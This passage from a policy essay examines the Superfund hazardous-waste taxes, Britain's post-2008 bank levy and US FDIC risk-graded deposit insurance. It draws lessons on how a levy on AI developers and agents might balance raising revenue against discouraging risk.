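Congress tried taxing hazardous waste on a small scale. From October 1983, disposal sites paid $2.13 for each dry ton that would stay there permanently. The tax raised less than $5.9 million in its first year, while the oil and feedstock taxes were raising about $250 million a year.

The money went into a separate fund, which was supposed to take over all legal liability for a disposal site once its owner had closed it properly and monitored it for up to five years. The tax was in effect an insurance premium, but it was the same for well-built and poorly built sites. The same problem later led the United States to base deposit insurance charges on risk. The Finance Committee worried that owners would have less reason to build durable sites if the government eventually took responsibility for them. A few leaks could also have cost far more than the fund held.

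Storage sites were also exempt from the hazardous waste tax, so an owner could run a site as storage for years, reclassify it as a disposal site just before closing it, and hand over the liability without ever having paid the tax. Congress repealed the tax in 1986. A risk charge on AI would have the same defect if paying it released a company from liability for what its models did.

### The case for a larger waste tax

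By then Congress had spent several years debating much larger waste taxes. Most of the proposals would have charged more for burying waste than for burning it, and nothing for recycling it. Their supporters pointed out that badly handled waste could create new Superfund sites, and that a tax on raw materials did little to prevent this.

The difficulty was that the tax would raise less as it succeeded. Carol and Rubin (1985) compared two versions in a Congressional Budget Office staff paper, *Hazardous Waste Generation, Management, and Expected Waste-End Tax Revenues*. A graded tax of $5 to $25 a ton, depending on how companies treated or disposed of the waste, would raise $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion in 1986 but $0.4 billion to $1.0 billion in 1990. A flat tax of $5 a ton would raise $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion in each year.

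The higher figures assume that companies produce as much waste as before. Even then, revenue from the graded tax falls by about 41%, because companies switch to waste-handling methods taxed at lower rates. Holm would count much of that fall as a success. But federal rules adopted in 1984 were already pushing companies away from landfill, so the tax would not be the only cause of the switch.

Carlson and Bausell suggest a government could raise the tax rates as the base shrinks. That would maintain revenue for a while but also make evasion more profitable.

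### When a tax leads to dumping

The Finance Committee chose to study a waste tax instead of enacting one, partly because it feared illegal "midnight" dumping. According to GAO's figures, burying a ton of waste in bulk cost between $33 and $83. One bill would have added about $96 per ton for the most hazardous waste, raising disposal costs by 116% to 292%, and about $12 per ton for the least hazardous, raising them by no more than 38%. The tax would therefore have increased the incentive to dump illegally most for the waste that does the most harm when dumped.

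This makes evasion more serious for a corrective tax than for a revenue levy. If a shop hides its sales, Reyes loses some revenue, but if a factory dumps its waste in a ditch to avoid Holm's tax, the tax may increase total damage. Suppose a ton of waste does $20 of damage in a proper landfill and $500 in a ditch. A $20 tax that leads factories to produce 10 fewer tons avoids $200 of damage. If it also leads one factory to dump a single ton in a ditch, that adds $480, for a net increase of $280.

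Carol and Rubin answer the argument about dumping with a strong case that evasion is not a problem only for taxes. The 1984 rules also made disposal more expensive, and they banned some wastes from landfill, which is equivalent to an infinite tax. The government would have to watch for illegal dumping whether or not it taxed waste, and a tax might even help because companies would have to keep better records. But a tax on top of the new rules would still increase the incentive to dump.

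Nobody knew how much dumping was already going on. The main safeguard was the manifest, a document that accompanied each load of waste from the factory to the disposal site. GAO's *Illegal Disposal of Hazardous Waste* found that manifests might deter illegal disposal but could not detect it. Routine inspections hadn't detected it either, because they mostly checked whether companies had followed procedures.

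A refundable deposit would make evasion less attractive, and an essay from the Hoover Institution recommends a version of it for hazardous waste. Suppose proper disposal costs $80 a ton. With a $25 waste tax, a factory that dumps a ton saves $105. If the factory instead pays a $25 deposit when it buys the chemical and gets it back on proof of proper disposal, dumping saves only $55. Someone would still have to check that the proof was genuine. The scheme also returns most of the money to careful companies, so it would do little for Reyes.

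### What happened in the states

At least 11 states had tried waste taxes by 1984, which gave Congress some evidence to go on. GAO examined three of them. Its figures for the taxes on companies that produced waste are:

| State and year of the tax | Expected revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first year | $10 million | $3 million |
| New Hampshire, first and second years | $700,000 a year | about $80,000 a year |
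| California, 1981 | $10 million | $9.2 million |
| California, 1982 | $9.4 million | $7.6 million |

Most of the shortfall seems to have had causes other than the waste tax destroying its own base. New Hampshire had relied on a 1977 survey that defined hazardous waste so vaguely that it overstated the taxable amount almost ninefold. New York expected to tax about a million tons but taxed 328,000. The official in charge blamed a weak economy for $1.75 million of the $7 million shortfall, and the loss of waste from other states for at least $0.5 million. He also thought that the original forecast had been too high and that some companies had misused the recycling exemption.

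He did not consider under-reporting a major cause, because companies had left only $7,000 in tax unpaid. That is weak evidence, since companies are not billed for waste they don't report.

California's experience shows how hard it is to measure a tax's effect. Taxable waste fell from about 3.5 million tons in 1981 to 2.5 million in 1982, but about 717,000 tons of the drop came from one mining company that had started storing its waste for recycling. The tax was probably not the main reason, since the company saved only about $65,000 at the 1982 rate of 9 cents a ton for mining waste. State officials couldn't fully explain the rest of the drop.

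California set its rates after companies had reported their waste, so that the tax would raise a fixed sum. When the reported tonnage fell, the main rate rose from $6.52 to $9.29 a ton, but the tax still didn't raise the full amount. Casar has suggested a similar automatic increase for a token tax.

None of the three states could say whether its tax had improved how companies handled waste. They had few records from before the tax, and officials thought other policies mattered more. The law that created the Superfund could make companies pay to clean up their old waste, and stricter rules were making landfill more expensive. This roughly followed Tinbergen's rule of using a separate policy for each goal, with liability and regulation changing behaviour while the feedstock tax raised money.

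There is better evidence that waste taxes changed where waste went. Three disposal companies in New York told GAO they lost out-of-state business after the tax began, and two put the loss at up to a third. *NIMBY Taxes Matter* (Levinson 1997) found that state taxes significantly deterred shipments across state lines. Because states that received a lot of waste tended to impose the taxes, disposal became more spread out across the country.

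A state may be content for its waste to go elsewhere, because the place that receives hazardous waste bears most of the environmental harm and gets very little of the benefit (Chunsuttiwat, 2021). But when a ton goes to a landfill in Ohio instead of New York, New York loses the tax revenue and the country still has a ton of waste in the ground. Only a national tax could avoid this, and even then some waste might go abroad.

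### The taxes lapse and return

In 1986 Congress broadened the base further. The Finance Committee had proposed a tax of $8 on every $10,000 of manufacturers' sales, arguing that responsibility for toxic waste extended well beyond oil and chemicals. Congress instead chose a 0.12% tax on corporate income above $2 million a year, which companies paid whether or not they handled anything hazardous. It also extended the chemical tax to imported products made from the taxed chemicals. By 1995 the tax on crude oil had reached 9.7 cents a barrel, about 12 times the original rate.

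Dedicated taxes supplied about two thirds of the $10.2 billion that the trust fund collected in its first 11 years, according to Congressional Budget Office testimony. Congress let all of them expire at the end of 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) reports that the fund had spent the remaining tax money by 2003 and then relied mainly on general revenue. Ordinary taxpayers therefore supplied most of the money for nearly two decades. The feedstock tax had been simple to run, so ease of collection evidently doesn't protect a tax from losing political support.

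In November 2021 Congress revived the chemical tax at twice the old rates, effective July 2022. It now ranges from 44 cents to $9.74 a ton. Consumer prices were by then about three and a half times their 1980 level, so even the doubled rates were worth little more than half the originals. The oil tax returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, and this time Congress tied it to inflation. Congress did not revive the tax on corporate income.

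Recent receipts have been well below official forecasts. For fiscal 2024, the government expected $1.69 billion from chemicals and $858 million from oil, but it later put the money available at $473 million from chemicals (28% of the forecast) and $732 million from oil (85%). For fiscal 2025, the combined forecast was $2.17 billion. OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* shows certified receipts of about $1.61 billion, or 74% of that forecast.

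Imports may explain some of the shortfall in chemical tax revenue. The tax covers imported substances if taxed chemicals make up more than 20% of their weight or value, and the Congressional Research Service warns that their composition can be hard to establish. Revenue can be hard to forecast even when a tax has a broad base and few payers. The Environmental Protection Agency had planned to pay for most of the programme from the taxes, so it had to ask for another $300 million in ordinary funding for 2025.

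Chemical manufacturers again want Congress to repeal the Superfund tax on chemicals. In *Why the Superfund Excise Tax on Chemicals Should Be Repealed* (2025), their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, objects that a company pays whether or not it has any connection to a polluted site. This is true, and hard to avoid when a government taxes the raw material instead of the waste.

### Lessons for a levy on AI

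Like the chemical industry, AI has a small number of companies near the start of its supply chain. A few developers train the leading models, and a few cloud companies run much of the world's AI. Reyes could collect most of her revenue from them without sending tax forms to millions of customers. But, like the feedstock tax, taxing them would give customers little reason to be more careful.

Holm would face the same dumping problem if he charged extra for requests that look dangerous. The people who would pay the most have the strongest reason to disguise what they are doing or go elsewhere. An AI provider can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account, but someone who switches to a downloaded model to avoid the charge also avoids these safeguards. Holm could then lose both the revenue and the safeguards, just as illegally dumped waste avoids both the tax and the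 lined landfill.

A refund for proof of careful use might work better, at least for companies. A business could recover part of its charge by showing that staff had supervised its agents, but people planning an attack would forgo the refund.

The biggest difference is that hazardous waste is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Estimates of the total amount of waste were still very uncertain in the 1980s, when a new federal survey raised the figure for one year from 40 million tons to 150 million. But an inspector could weigh a truck or test a drum, and Congress could base its tax rates on the waste in the ground at known sites. A government that wants to price the risk of an AI catastrophe has no such record. A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, although the right charge would differ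 by a factor of 100.

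## Bank taxes after the 2008 crisis: one British levy with two aims

By the end of 2009, the British government had yet to recover 6.1% of a year's GDP that it had spent rescuing banks in the 2008 crisis. The figure was 4.8% in Germany and 3.6% in the United States. In the G20, a group of large economies, the countries that went through a full banking crisis had also lost output worth about 26% of GDP. These estimates come from *A Fair and Substantial Contribution by the Financial Sector*, a report by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to G20 leaders, reprinted in *Financial Sector Taxation* (Claessens, Keen and Pazarbasioglu 2010).

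The leaders wanted to know how banks could pay for their own rescues. *Fair and Substantial* (Cottarelli, 2010) adds a second purpose, to make future crises less likely and less costly. The IMF therefore had to satisfy both Reyes and Holm, and it proposed a separate tax for each.

### The IMF's two taxes

The first, the Financial Stability Contribution, was a charge on what a financial firm owes, excluding its equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. A bank that funds £100 of loans with £97 of borrowing fails if the loans lose more than 3% of their value, while one that borrows £90 can survive a loss of 10%. The charge would start at a flat rate for each type of firm and later vary with the danger each firm posed. Claessens and colleagues estimate that an average rate of 0.1% would raise between 2% and 4% of GDP over about ten years, roughly what past crises had cost governments.

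The second was a Financial Activities Tax on the sum of a firm's profits and pay. Governments would use it if they wanted more money than the first tax raised. In Britain, a 5% rate might have raised about 0.3% of GDP a year. A bank's bill would depend on how much it earned, regardless of how it earned the money, so it would have little reason to change its business. Reyes would like that, but it makes the tax a poor way to reduce risk.

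An ordinary profits tax can encourage risk. Suppose a bank's owners are comfortable with a bet that could gain or lose £10 million. If the government takes half of any gain and refunds half of any loss, the owners can double the bet to £20 million and still gain or lose only £10 million after tax. The IMF therefore warned in its report that a tax meant to discourage risk has to take a rising share of high profits. One version of the Financial Activities Tax would have done this by taxing only returns above a high threshold, though the IMF thought there might be better ways to discourage risk.

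The IMF staff kept the two taxes apart because they thought "no single instrument is likely to achieve all these objectives", which is close to Tinbergen's rule. But the first tax was still supposed to both pay for rescues and discourage risk. Those aims conflict less than Reyes's and Holm's do. If banks became safer, the government would expect to spend less on rescues, so it could collect less. Safer AI, however, wouldn't reduce the help that Reyes's displaced workers need.

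The IMF rejected a tax on every financial transaction, the idea that later inspired Slesinsky's fee on calls to language models. The number of trades a bank makes is a poor measure of the damage its failure would do. That damage depends more on the bank's size, its connections to other firms and how easily others could replace it.

### What the British levy taxed

Britain announced a bank levy in June 2010 and began charging it in January 2011. *Bank Levy Review 2013* (2013), a consultation by the British tax authority HMRC, traces the design to the IMF's first tax. But the government gave the levy both aims. In HM Treasury's *Government introduces bank levy* (2011), a minister said it would raise £2.5 billion a year towards reducing the deficit and encourage banks to rely less on risky short-term funding.

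A bank that makes 20-year mortgages with money it borrows for three months has to renew its borrowing four times a year. If lenders refuse, it may have to sell its assets at a loss or fail, even if its borrowers are still paying their mortgages. The levy charged this kind of funding the most:

| Source of a bank's funds | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' equity | Exempt | It absorbs losses |
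| Deposits covered by a protection scheme | Exempt | Savers are less likely to withdraw them in a crisis |
| Borrowing due within a year | Full rate | Lenders can soon refuse to renew it |
| Borrowing due after a year, and most uninsured deposits | Half rate | It is more stable |
| First £20 billion of taxable funds | Exempt | Small banks pose less danger to the system |

Banks could also deduct high-quality assets that they could sell quickly in an emergency.

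At the main 2011 rates of 0.075% for short-term borrowing and 0.0375% for longer-term borrowing, a large bank that replaced £1 billion of three-month borrowing with two-year borrowing saved almost £375,000 a year in tax. The switch was worthwhile if the interest rate on the two-year borrowing was less than about 0.0375 percentage points higher. The levy therefore gave banks a small incentive to borrow for longer, as the government wanted.

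The exemptions sometimes reflected risk poorly. HMRC found that banks could exclude all their American deposits because of how the United States calculates its insurance fee, while a cap on the Swiss scheme limited how much of their Swiss deposits they could exclude. When one bank lent cash to another against a government bond, both could use the same bond to reduce their tax.

### Raising rates to meet a revenue target

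As the law firm CMS noted in *UK bank levy prevention or cure*, the government was aiming for a sum of money rather than a particular rate. It had to keep raising the rate because the levy kept bringing in less than expected. The table combines the rates in *BKLM154700*, a page of HMRC's tax manual, with the earlier plans recorded in *Bank levy* (2025) by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster. The first plan in the table, 0.04% for 2011, comes from an HM Treasury press release. The rate on longer-term funding was always half the rate shown.

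| Period | Short-term rate | Earlier plan for that period |
|---|---|---|
| January to February 2011 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| March to April 2011 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| May to December 2011 | 0.075% | 0.05% |
| 2012 | 0.088% | 0.078% |
| 2013 | 0.130% | 0.105% |
| January 2014 to March 2015 | 0.156% | 0.142% |
| April to December 2015 | 0.21% | 0.156% |
| 2016 | 0.18% | |
| 2017 to 2020 | 0.17%, falling to 0.14% | |
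| 2021 onwards | 0.10% | |

The unusual rate for March and April 2011 brought the average for that year to 0.075%, the rate the government had originally planned for 2012. Even so, the levy raised only £1.6 billion in each of its first two financial years, according to HMRC's *Pay-As-You-Earn and corporate tax receipts from the banking sector* (2013).

To raise £2.5 billion at a rate of 0.075%, the levy needed a tax base equivalent to about £3.3 trillion of short-term borrowing. By late 2013 the government expected a rate of 0.156% to raise £2.9 billion in 2015-16, which implies a base of about £1.9 trillion, or 44% less. The levy may not have caused most of this difference. The OBR says the government initially overestimated the base, which then shrank faster than expected. Banks were also adjusting to stricter regulation and a weak economy. In 2013 HMRC was still asking them how much each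 of these causes mattered.

Some of the increases had nothing to do with the base. HMRC's *Bank Levy Review Summary of Responses* explains that the rise to 0.156% was also meant to take account of banks' gains from cuts in corporation tax. HMRC justified the rise to 0.21% on the grounds that banks were strengthening their balance sheets and returning to profit. Reyes would find this sensible, since profitable banks can afford more tax. Holm would object that a bank with a stronger balance sheet is less likely to fail and should, if anything, pay a lower rate.

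Under a fixed revenue target, a bank can still reduce its tax bill by becoming safer than its rivals, but the industry's total bill stays the same. Suppose ten equal banks together owe £2.5 billion, or £250 million each. If one halves its taxable borrowing, the government has to raise the rate slightly to meet its target, but that bank's bill still falls to about £132 million. If all ten halve their borrowing, the rate doubles and each still pays £250 million.

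### From a levy on borrowing to a surcharge on profits

The higher rate also made some ordinary lending unprofitable. Suppose a bank borrows £1 billion short-term, lends it, and earns £1.2 million a year before the levy. At 0.075% it pays £750,000 and keeps £450,000. At 0.156% it pays £1.56 million and loses £360,000. A lender that isn't a bank could still earn the full £1.2 million. HM Treasury's *A bank levy banding approach* (2014) acknowledged that some low-margin business might be moving abroad or outside the banking sector.

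The Treasury considered replacing the rate with bands, each with a fixed charge. In one version, every bank with between £128 billion and £256 billion of liabilities above an exempt amount would have paid £299.5 million, and banks above that range would have paid £599 million. A bank could have borrowed another £1 billion without paying more levy if it stayed within its band. The Treasury hoped this would make revenue more predictable and stop the levy from driving away low-margin business, but it accepted that banks would have less reason to make their funding safer.

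Banks disliked the plan, under which a bank near the top of its band might have owed another £299.5 million because of a small change in its balance sheet. In June 2014 the minister responsible, Leadsom (2014), dropped it after respondents said it would make their bills less certain and give them stronger reasons to move business overseas.

A year later the government instead announced an 8% surcharge on bank profits from January 2016, together with yearly cuts to the levy until 2021. HMRC's *Bank Levy* put the extra revenue from the two changes at £555 million in 2017-18, falling to £105 million by 2020-21 as the cuts to the levy grew.

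Britain had therefore moved closer to the IMF's original plan. The surcharge covered profits but not pay, and it could raise money without making borrowing more expensive. The government now needed less revenue from the levy and could have set the levy's rate according to risk, but it cut the rate on a timetable fixed years in advance.

It also stopped taxing British banks on their overseas business from 2021. In 2014 the Treasury had called a bank's worldwide balance sheet the best measure of the risk it posed to the British economy. HMRC's *Re-scoping of the Bank Levy* attributes the change to developments in regulation. That would be a good reason if regulators in other countries had become better at containing local bank failures. But the change also removed a competitive disadvantage that British banks had complained about.

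In April 2023 the government cut the surcharge from 8% to 3% and raised corporation tax from 19% to 25%. The total tax rate on bank profits rose only from 27% to 28%, according to *Bank taxation*, a report by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. The OBR expects the levy to raise £1.4 billion in 2025-26, about half the forecast made in 2013.

### Safer funding and riskier assets

Several other European countries introduced bank levies after the crisis. Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2013), in *Can Taxes Tame The Banks*, studied how banks responded. Banks that faced a levy borrowed less, which made their funding safer, but they also held riskier assets. The safer funding clearly outweighed the riskier assets for banks with high capital ratios (plenty of equity relative to their assets), while the two effects cancelled out exactly for banks with low capital ratios.

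*Can taxes tame the banks*, the version published in the *Economic Journal* in 2019, reaches a similar conclusion. Banks relied more on equity but took more risk with their assets, and any fall in total risk came mainly from banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability.

Rules on bank capital may explain part of this. Suppose regulators require £8 of equity for every £100 of loans, and none for government bonds. A bank has £8 billion of equity, £100 billion of loans and £100 billion of bonds, so it can't make any more loans. A levy on borrowing then leads it to raise its equity to £10 billion. The rules now allow £125 billion of loans, and the bank sells £25 billion of bonds to fund the extra loans. A loss of 8% on its loans would still wipe out its equity, as it would have before the levy.

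A bank that began with £16 billion of equity could already have made those extra loans. Equity wasn't limiting its lending, so the bank is more likely to stay safer after adding more.

The IMF had considered taxing banks on their risk-weighted assets but was concerned about duplicating existing capital rules. A levy on borrowing therefore left the riskiness of assets to regulators. Taxing all assets at the same rate would not have accounted for that risk either, because a bank that swapped a safe bond for a risky loan of the same value would owe the same tax. A bank that replaced borrowing with equity would also owe the same tax.

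The European results are only indirect evidence about Britain's main corrective aim. A bank can make a sudden withdrawal of funds less likely by replacing three-month borrowing with two-year borrowing, without raising any equity or making its loans less risky.

### How much the revenue target displaced the corrective aim

The rate's history suggests that revenue took priority. The government raised the rate when receipts fell short, when corporation tax fell and when banks could afford to pay more. It also considered a system of bands that would have weakened the incentive to choose safer funding. Once the profits surcharge could raise the money instead, the government cut the levy's rate by more than half.

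The main evidence that the levy served both aims is its base. Reyes would have wanted to tax insured deposits, a large and stable source of revenue, but the government left them out. It also kept the half rate for longer-term funding through every change to the levy. As the main rate rose from 0.075% to 0.21%, the discount for borrowing long-term rose from 0.0375 to 0.105 percentage points, so raising the rate for revenue also strengthened the incentive to borrow long-term. Banks told HMRC in 2013 that the levy encouraged safer funding, though new rules were pushing them in the same direction.

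The rate may even have been closer to the right one at its peak of 0.21%. Claessens and colleagues estimate that the expectation of a government rescue let the largest institutions borrow about 0.2 percentage points more cheaply on average (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5). The peak rate roughly cancels that average advantage on short-term borrowing. This is a reason to doubt that the revenue target pushed the rate too high, though it doesn't show that the rate was correct, because the advantage to a bank is not the same as the marginal damage to everyone else.

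The £2.5 billion target was also modest, at about 0.16% of Britain's 2010 GDP of about £1.6 trillion. The IMF's estimate of what countries should set aside works out at 0.2% to 0.4% of GDP a year, and more for countries with unusually large financial sectors, such as Britain.

On balance, the aim of discouraging risky funding shaped the levy's base, and the revenue target determined its rate. The levy probably served both aims to some extent, but nothing ensured that the rate Britain needed for its budget would match the harm from risky funding. When the government found another source of money, it cut the rate without first showing that risky funding had become less harmful.

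### When risk moves to an untaxed activity

A levy on AI could produce a similar shift within a company. Suppose Holm charges companies $5 for each agent they run, because he worries that nobody is watching the agents closely. A company with 1,000 agents that can read documents and draft replies owes $5,000. It then replaces them with 200 agents that can also make payments, change software and start other programs without asking anyone. Its tax falls to $1,000, but the chance of losing control of the agents may have increased.

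The evidence from banks suggests that average behaviour could hide this problem. Careful companies might run fewer agents without changing what each agent is permitted to do, while companies under the most commercial pressure might give each remaining agent more power. The total number of agents would then fall even if the most dangerous companies became no safer.

Holm could tax agents' permissions as well as their number, but he would then have to decide how much more dangerous it is for an agent to make payments than to change software. It would be simpler to tax only the number of agents and use a rule to limit what they can do. That rule should not loosen as the company pays less tax. For example, suppose a rule allowed a certain number of risky permissions for each human supervisor. If running fewer agents left the company with supervisors to spare, it could use their time to justify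 more permissions, much as the bank in the earlier example used its extra equity to justify more loans. A rule that no agent may move money without human approval would avoid this problem.

Risk can also move to a company that doesn't pay the tax. The IMF wanted its first tax to cover every kind of financial institution, because a tax on banks alone would push dangerous business towards insurers, investment funds and other lenders. Safer types of institution would have paid a lower rate instead of being exempt. A similar tax on AI would include smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, at a lower rate if they pose less danger.

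A fixed revenue target would cause more trouble in AI than it did in banking, because so few companies develop the leading models. If two equal companies share a target of $2.5 billion, each owes $1.25 billion. At a fixed tax rate, a company that halves its taxable activity saves $625 million. Under a fixed target, it saves only about $417 million, because its cut raises the rate needed to meet the target. A sole taxpayer would save nothing by becoming safer, because it would still owe the full target.

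## US deposit insurance: charges graded by risk and tied to a fund target

US banks' deposit insurance charges come closer than the British levy to giving both Reyes and Holm what they want from a single payment. When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays the bank's depositors, normally up to $250,000 each, from a fund that banks pay into. The FDIC sets the overall level of the charges to bring the fund to a target size, and it charges riskier banks a higher rate.

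### How the FDIC calculates a bank's bill

The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) gives the basic formula:

annual charge = (total assets − tangible equity) × rate

Tangible equity is equity without items such as goodwill, which would be worth little if the bank failed. Subtracting tangible equity from assets leaves roughly what the bank owes, so the base resembles the British one, except that it includes insured deposits.

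The rate depends on how likely the bank is to fail. For an established bank with less than $10 billion of assets, examiners rate its capital, management, loans and other features from 1 (strong) to 5 (weak). The FDIC combines these ratings with seven figures from the bank's accounts that helped to predict past failures up to three years ahead, including its bad loans and recent growth. It multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weight on bad loans were 1 (an invented figure), a bank whose bad loans rose from 1% to 4% of its assets would pay 3 cents more a year per $100 of its base.

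The examiners' overall rating then sets a floor and a ceiling. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, list the limits that applied from 2016, and the FDIC added 2 cents to every rate in 2023. The current limits are therefore:

| Overall rating | Lowest rate per $100 | Highest rate per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 cents | 18 cents |
| 3 | 8 cents | 32 cents |
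| 4 or 5 | 18 cents | 32 cents |

Suppose two banks each have $1 billion of assets. One has plenty of equity and excellent accounts, while the other has a rating of 4 and a lot of bad loans.

| | Safe bank | Risky bank |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible equity | $120 million | $60 million |
| Base | $880 million | $940 million |
| Rate per $100 | 5 cents | 32 cents |
| Annual charge | $440,000 | $3.0 million |

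The risky bank would save about $2.5 million a year if it recovered enough to qualify for the safe bank's rate, but a small improvement might save it nothing. If its accounts imply a rate of 40 cents, the ceiling cuts that to 32, and an improvement worth 5 cents would still leave it paying 32. The ceiling therefore weakens the incentive for the riskiest banks to improve.

Large banks pay rates in the same range of 5 to 32 cents, but the FDIC also estimates how much their failure would cost the fund. Banks of any size can get a discount for long-term debt that would absorb losses before the FDIC did.

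### From flat rates to graded ones

For almost 60 years every bank paid the same rate, at first about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. A bank that took more risk kept the extra profit, and the other banks helped pay if it failed. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC in 1991 to charge according to risk. The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and examiners' ratings, and from 1993 it charged the strongest group 23 cents and the weakest 31.

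The weakest banks paid only about a third more for deposit insurance than the strongest, though they were 37 times as likely to fail. In their history for the FDIC, Garnett and colleagues report five-year failure rates of 0.77% for the strongest group and 28.84% for the weakest, based on data from 1985 to 2000.

Much of this happened because the fund needed money to recover from the earlier failures. Most banks were in the strongest group, so that group had to pay most of the cost. The FDIC could have charged the weakest banks far more, but it feared pushing them into failure, which would have caused the loss that the charge was supposed to prevent. Pigou's smoky factory doesn't raise this problem, because it stops making smoke if the tax forces it to close.

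### Free insurance once the fund was full

A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks while the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. About 95% of banks then paid nothing for roughly ten years. The table uses rates from the FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024), in cents per $100, before adjustments for particular kinds of debt and deposits. Rates before 1997 are for the main bank fund, since savings institutions had a separate one.

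| Period | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to June 1995 | 23 | 31 | 8 |
| July to December 1995 | 4 | 31 | 27 |
| 1996 to 2006 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 2007 to 2008 | 5 | 43 | 38 |
| January to March 2009 | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| April 2009 to March 2011 | 12 | 45 | 33 |
| April 2011 to June 2016 | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| July 2016 to 2022 | 3 | 30 | 27 |
| 2023 onwards | 5 | 32 | 27 |

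Garnett and colleagues say the ban severely limited the FDIC's ability to charge for risk, but the table suggests a more mixed result. Once the fund was full, the gap between the rates charged to the strongest and weakest banks was more than three times as wide as in 1993, so a healthy bank had more to lose by becoming a weak one.

But during the free years, strong banks could grow without paying more. A strong bank that took in another $1 billion of deposits would have paid $2.3 million a year for them in 1993 and nothing in 1996, although the FDIC had another $1 billion at stake in either year. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion of deposits and had never paid for insurance. Even at 5 cents per $100, they would have owed $131 million a year.

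The ban also stopped the FDIC from charging different rates within the healthy group. When the FDIC later divided that group into quarters by risk, banks in the riskiest quarter were nine times as likely to fail as those in the safest. All banks in the group had paid 23 cents in 1993 and nothing from 1996.

Congress ended the ban in February 2006 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005. The FDIC began charging every bank in 2007, with rates of 5 to 7 cents for the healthy group. But Congress also gave older banks about $4.7 billion of credits for their past contributions, so just before the financial crisis the fund collected less than the new rates would otherwise have raised.

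### Higher charges after failures

Bank failures emptied the fund, which was about $21 billion in deficit by the end of 2009. In January of that year, the FDIC had raised its lowest rate from 5 to 12 cents per $100 of deposits. The minimum bill for a healthy bank with $1 billion of deposits rose from $500,000 to $1.2 million during a recession, even if the bank was no riskier than before. Holm would object that the bank's rate should depend on the harm it might do in future, and Reyes would have preferred to collect the money when banks could more easily afford it.

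The FDIC later calculated that a steady average rate of 5.29 cents would have kept the fund above zero through the two most recent banking crises. The fund would have needed to hold more than 2% of insured deposits before each crisis began, so in 2010 the FDIC made 2% its long-term target. It plans to lower rates in steps once the fund passes that level, instead of letting most banks stop paying.

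The fund has not yet reached its 2% target. In June 2025 it held $145.3 billion, or 1.36% of insured deposits, according to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). At 2%, it would have held about $214 billion.

In 2020 the fund fell below its legal minimum, by then 1.35%, mainly because deposits grew quickly during the pandemic. The FDIC responded by adding 2 cents to every rate from 2023. This raised the safest banks' bills by two thirds and the riskiest banks' by about 7%, but the gap between their rates stayed at 27 cents. A bank's reward for becoming safer depends on that gap, so the FDIC raised more money without lowering the price on risk. In Tinbergen's terms, the levy contains two instruments, the common amount and the gaps between rates, even though each bank receives one bill.

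After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected their depositors in full, including those with more than $250,000. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost from other banks, which it did through a different kind of charge, a special assessment. The rate was 3.36 cents a quarter per $100 of uninsured deposits, excluding each banking group's first $5 billion, according to the FDIC's guide to the assessment. In December 2025 the FDIC's staff recommended cutting the eighth payment to 2.97 cents to avoid collecting too much. With that cut, a bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits pays about $53 million over the eight quarters.

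The FDIC based this charge on deposits at the end of 2022, before the failures, so banks couldn't reduce their bills by changing how they funded themselves. This fully serves Reyes's aim, but it serves Holm's only if banks expect to be charged the same way next time and start relying less on uninsured deposits now.

By June 2026 the fund held 1.43% of insured deposits, its highest level in decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*. That month the FDIC proposed cutting initial rates by 2 cents for small banks and 1 cent for large ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Banks would save $4 billion a year, roughly a third of their total bill (Jon Hill, 2026, *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts*). The FDIC would keep the 2% target but take longer to reach it. Equal cuts for all small banks would leave the differences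 between their rates unchanged, so Holm has little reason to object. Reyes has reason to worry, because the FDIC wants to reduce charges soon after the fund reached the legal minimum, while it is still well below what past crises required.

The proposal is also relevant to Holm because it would let large banks reduce their rate by up to another cent if they took steps to make their failure cheaper to handle, such as sharing information in advance. An AI regulator could offer a similar discount to a company that showed it could shut down its agents quickly.

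### Did the charges match the risk?

The FDIC's own figures for 2007 to 2012, which Garnett and colleagues report, show that it generally put banks in the right order.

| Risk category | Rate per $100 in 2007–08 | Failed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy group, safest quarter | 5 cents | 0.51% |
| Healthy group, riskiest quarter | up to 7 cents | 4.57% |
| Second category | 10 cents | 4.82% |
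| Third category | 28 cents | 13.09% |
| Weakest category | 43 cents | 60.60% |

The rates still differed too little. Banks in the weakest category were 119 times as likely to fail as those in the safest quarter but paid only about nine times the rate. If each failure cost the FDIC 20% of the bank's deposits (an invented figure), a charge equal to the expected loss at these failure rates would be about 2 cents a year per $100 of deposits for the safest quarter and $2.42 for the weakest category. Both charges are too high as long-run averages because those years included a crisis.

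The FDIC introduced its current formula for small banks' charges in 2016, after testing how well it would have ranked banks by risk before and during the crisis. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every bank that failed ranked as riskier than every bank that survived. For failures in the three years after 2006, the old method scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. For the three years after 2010, they scored 0.94 and 0.97. The old method worked well once banks were visibly in trouble, but poorly just before the crisis, when a warning would have been most useful. The new formula's scores probably overstate its accuracy, because the FDIC used many of the same failures to build and test it.

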